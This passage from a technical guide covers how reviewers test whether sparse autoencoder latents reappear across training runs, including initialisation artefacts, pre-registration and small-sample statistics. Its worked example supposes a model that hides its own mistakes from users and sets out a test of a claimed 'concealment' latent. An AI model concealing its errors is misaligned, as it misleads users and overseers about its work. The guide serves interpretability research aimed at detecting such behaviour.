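minimise ½‖x − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ), with every a ≥ 0

The method that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026 solves this approximately in 30 steps. It then readjusts the sizes of the active latents without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise shrink them, and uses the result to update the dictionary. Another penalty discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. The method's dictionaries agreed across seeds much better than the average of six SAE types, but only 1.9% better on directions and 13.3% better on codes than the best of the six on each measure. For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long per token as TopK, not counting the language model's own computation. Nobody has shown that the gains hold for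 models with billions of parameters.

One of the six was Nelson and colleagues' modified TopK SAE, which discourages dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction. It also allows negative activations, so a single latent can stand for two opposite features. A reviewer who uses it has to check the sign of the activation as well as the direction.

**Pooling** combines several finished dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the latents from many seeds, dropped any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They then trained the merged dictionary on about 2 million more tokens. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough to remove most of the unstable latents, and benchmark scores stayed close to those of an ordinary SAE. They also tried giving low-variance directions more weight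 in the loss, which reduced instability too but made reconstruction much worse.

Pooling makes a good dictionary for later use, but that dictionary provides weak independent confirmation. Its latents come from training runs that the reviewer has already counted. Pooling also removes latents that rarely reappear across those runs, so the claimed latent could be missing from the pool even if some of the source dictionaries contained it.

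### Is agreement still evidence if the recipe produces it?

The archetypal result shows how a method can appear to make dictionaries agree. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that its standard implementation starts every run from the same cluster centres. The decoders are therefore identical before training begins, whatever the seed. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start, they also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting dictionary. The table gives the average distance between matched latents from two runs, where distance is 1 minus the cosine:

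| Method | Starting dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK | Shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With a shared start, the runs agreed more closely without the archetypal constraint than with it. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. They tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, with default settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere. But the high agreement in the original experiments isn't evidence that independent runs find the same dictionary.

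They also found that the cosine can be inflated because activations often share a large average component. Cluster centres contain this component too, so they point in more similar directions. On Pythia-160M, the mean cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when they subtracted the average activation. A reviewer should also subtract it before training with any method that builds its dictionary out of activations.

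The other recipes don't force two runs to start from the same point, but a constraint can still raise agreement among meaningless latents, which makes a match weaker evidence, just as a shared starting point does. Jedryszek and Crook mention an extreme case, mutual feature regularisation, which trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. Because this training rewards agreement, agreement between the SAEs is weak evidence about the model.

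A high score can also come from redundant latents. When Choi and colleagues left out their penalty on similar latents, agreement on directions in Pythia-160M was 0.84 instead of 0.81, but about a quarter of the dictionary consisted of near-duplicates, compared with none when they used the penalty.

Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, however, the methods and settings with higher agreement between seeds also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using agreement to compare recipes, at least when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

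A reviewer can check a constrained recipe in two ways. The first is to record the distance between two runs throughout training, as Brzozowski and Chung recommend. If the data are making the runs converge, the distance starts high and falls. The second is to apply the same recipe to a model with random weights, or to noise with the same correlations as the activations. If the runs agree just as closely in that case, the agreement comes from the recipe. Until a recipe has passed both checks on the model in question, the main test should use ordinary SAEs with separate random starts.

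### Fixing the rules first

A reviewer should choose one match criterion, threshold and dictionary width before training. Two criteria, three thresholds and five widths would give the reviewer 30 chances to find a match. If each had an independent 2% chance of a false match, at least one false match would occur 45% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the results are correlated in practice. A reviewer who wants to refute the developer could also choose the strictest combination to make a match less likely.

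The reviewer should therefore write down the following and publish it with a timestamp:

- the exact wording of the claim, including the snapshot, the layer and the texts it covers
- the match criterion and its threshold
- the widths, SAE types, training text and number of seeds
- the null baseline and the control features
- the results that would count as supported, contradicted and undecided

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) found in *PHYSSAE* that small networks that solve physics equations encode the individual terms of their own equations. They then made five predictions about three new equations before training networks on them, and all five held. They compared each result with a baseline of untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counted it only if it beat 95% of them. An easier baseline, made by randomly shuffling each quantity across space and time, was useless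 because every quantity passed it.

Registration also makes it harder to ignore a prediction that fails. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how fine-tuning changes which SAE latents fire together. Their registered measure gave the same result on a second model. Another registered experiment tested whether the change was specific to one stage of training. The effect reversed in two of three conditions, and the third failed a quality check. The researchers therefore claimed only that the pattern of activity had changed, not that the model's mechanism had.

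The same study gives a limit on what a small number of runs can prove. If a result stands out from k reruns of the same recipe, the strongest guarantee from its rank alone is

p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With four reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 5, however large the effect. Reaching 1 in 20 takes 19 reruns. Four runs give six pairs, but comparing the runs in pairs doesn't help because the pairs share the same runs. A reviewer with three or four dictionaries should therefore report the size of an effect and how it compares with the controls, not a very small p-value based on thousands of latents from the same runs.

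Chen and colleagues also had to withdraw one finding because they had computed some of their graphs on a different type of GPU. Changing the hardware alone altered the results about as much as changing the seed. A reviewer should record the hardware and software versions and use the same ones for the claimed latent and the controls. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) is a good example of which files to publish, as it came with its registration document, hashes of its data, and weights from before and after training. The starting weights are especially useful because anyone can use them to check that two runs started from different weights.

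### An invented claim, tested

Suppose a developer claims that a latent at layer 40 of its model represents concealment and is more active when the model hides its own mistake from a user than when it admits the mistake. The reviewer needs to judge separately whether the latent's direction reflects something in the model and whether "concealment" is the right label for it.

To test the direction, the reviewer registers a plan to train six dictionaries of the developer's width, three TopK and three ReLU, each with its own seed and with training text that includes agent transcripts. Training all six on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 72 A100-hours, based on the compute that Korznikov and colleagues report. A latent "returns" if at least two dictionaries of each type contain a matching latent, with a decoder cosine and an activation similarity of at least 0.7.

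The reviewer also needs latents for which the right answer is already known:

- **Known controls.** These are 20 latents from the developer's dictionary for concepts that a probe and a steering experiment have confirmed in the model, such as refusing a request or reporting a failed test. Nobody may choose them because they reappear easily, or the test would be too hard on the claimed latent. They should resemble it in how often they fire and in the other single-run statistics that Lim and colleagues use to predict stability.
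- **Null controls.** These are 20 latents from SAEs that the developer's recipe produced on noise with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. They should come from as many separate runs as the budget allows, since latents from one run share its accidents.

Someone outside the scoring team shuffles the 41 latents so the reviewer doesn't know which is the claimed latent until the scores are final.

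Let r be the number of known controls that return and s the number of null controls that return. If the claimed latent returns, the evidence favours the developer by about

(r + 1) / (s + 1)

If it doesn't return, the evidence counts against the developer by about

(21 − s) / (21 − r)

These are ratios of estimated return rates, with a small correction that keeps a count of zero from making a ratio infinite. The reviewer registers that a ratio of at least 10 decides the matter and that anything less leaves it undecided. Four possible results show how the rule works:

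| Known controls that return | Null controls that return | Claimed latent | Ratio | Verdict on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Returns | 18 in favour | Supported |
| 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Returns | 4.5 in favour | Undecided |
| 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Does not return | 5.3 against | Undecided |
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Does not return | 21 against | Contradicted |

The rule deliberately requires more of a failed match than of a match. If no null control returns, a match is decisive if at least 9 of the 20 known controls return, but a failed match is decisive only if at least 19 do. A search that misses 3 of 20 features known to exist is too unreliable to refute a claim about another one. Even if all 20 returned, the result would be misleading if concealment were much rarer than the control concepts, or more a matter of degree, because the controls would then be easier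 to find.

To test the label, the reviewer writes 60 new pairs of transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair contain the same mistake and have a similar tone, but the model hides the mistake in one and admits it in the other. The label is supported if the developer's latent is more active on the transcript with the hidden mistake in at least 48 pairs, and contradicted if this happens in 36 or fewer. A latent that was equally likely to be more active on either transcript would reach 48 in fewer than two in a million tests, while one that was more active on the hidden mistake 90% of the time would reach it in more than 99% of tests.

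This part of the test also needs a check with a known answer. Before looking at the latent, the reviewer trains a probe on separate examples and checks whether the probe can distinguish the two versions. If it can't, the transcripts may not produce the intended difference, and the verdict on the label is undecided.

Suppose the direction reappears in the new dictionaries, as in the top row of the table, which supports that part of the claim. Suppose also that the probe separates 56 of the 60 pairs, but the developer's latent is more active on the hidden version in only 33. The activations then contain information about concealment that this latent doesn't track. These results contradict both the label and the claim as the developer worded it.

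The reviewer might find a better label by reading the transcripts, perhaps that the model has noticed its own mistake, whether or not it admits it. The reviewer can report this as a hypothesis, but needs new transcripts to test it. If the count had been 41 instead of 33, the result for the original label would have been inconclusive, and the reviewer could not simply have added pairs until the count crossed a threshold. The registered plan would have had to include any second batch and the rule for combining it with the first.

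If the developer also claimed that the latent affects behaviour, the reviewer would need to register a steering or ablation test with its own controls. Li suggests screening matched pairs by the error at the SAE's own layer before measuring the effect on the output, which saves computing time.
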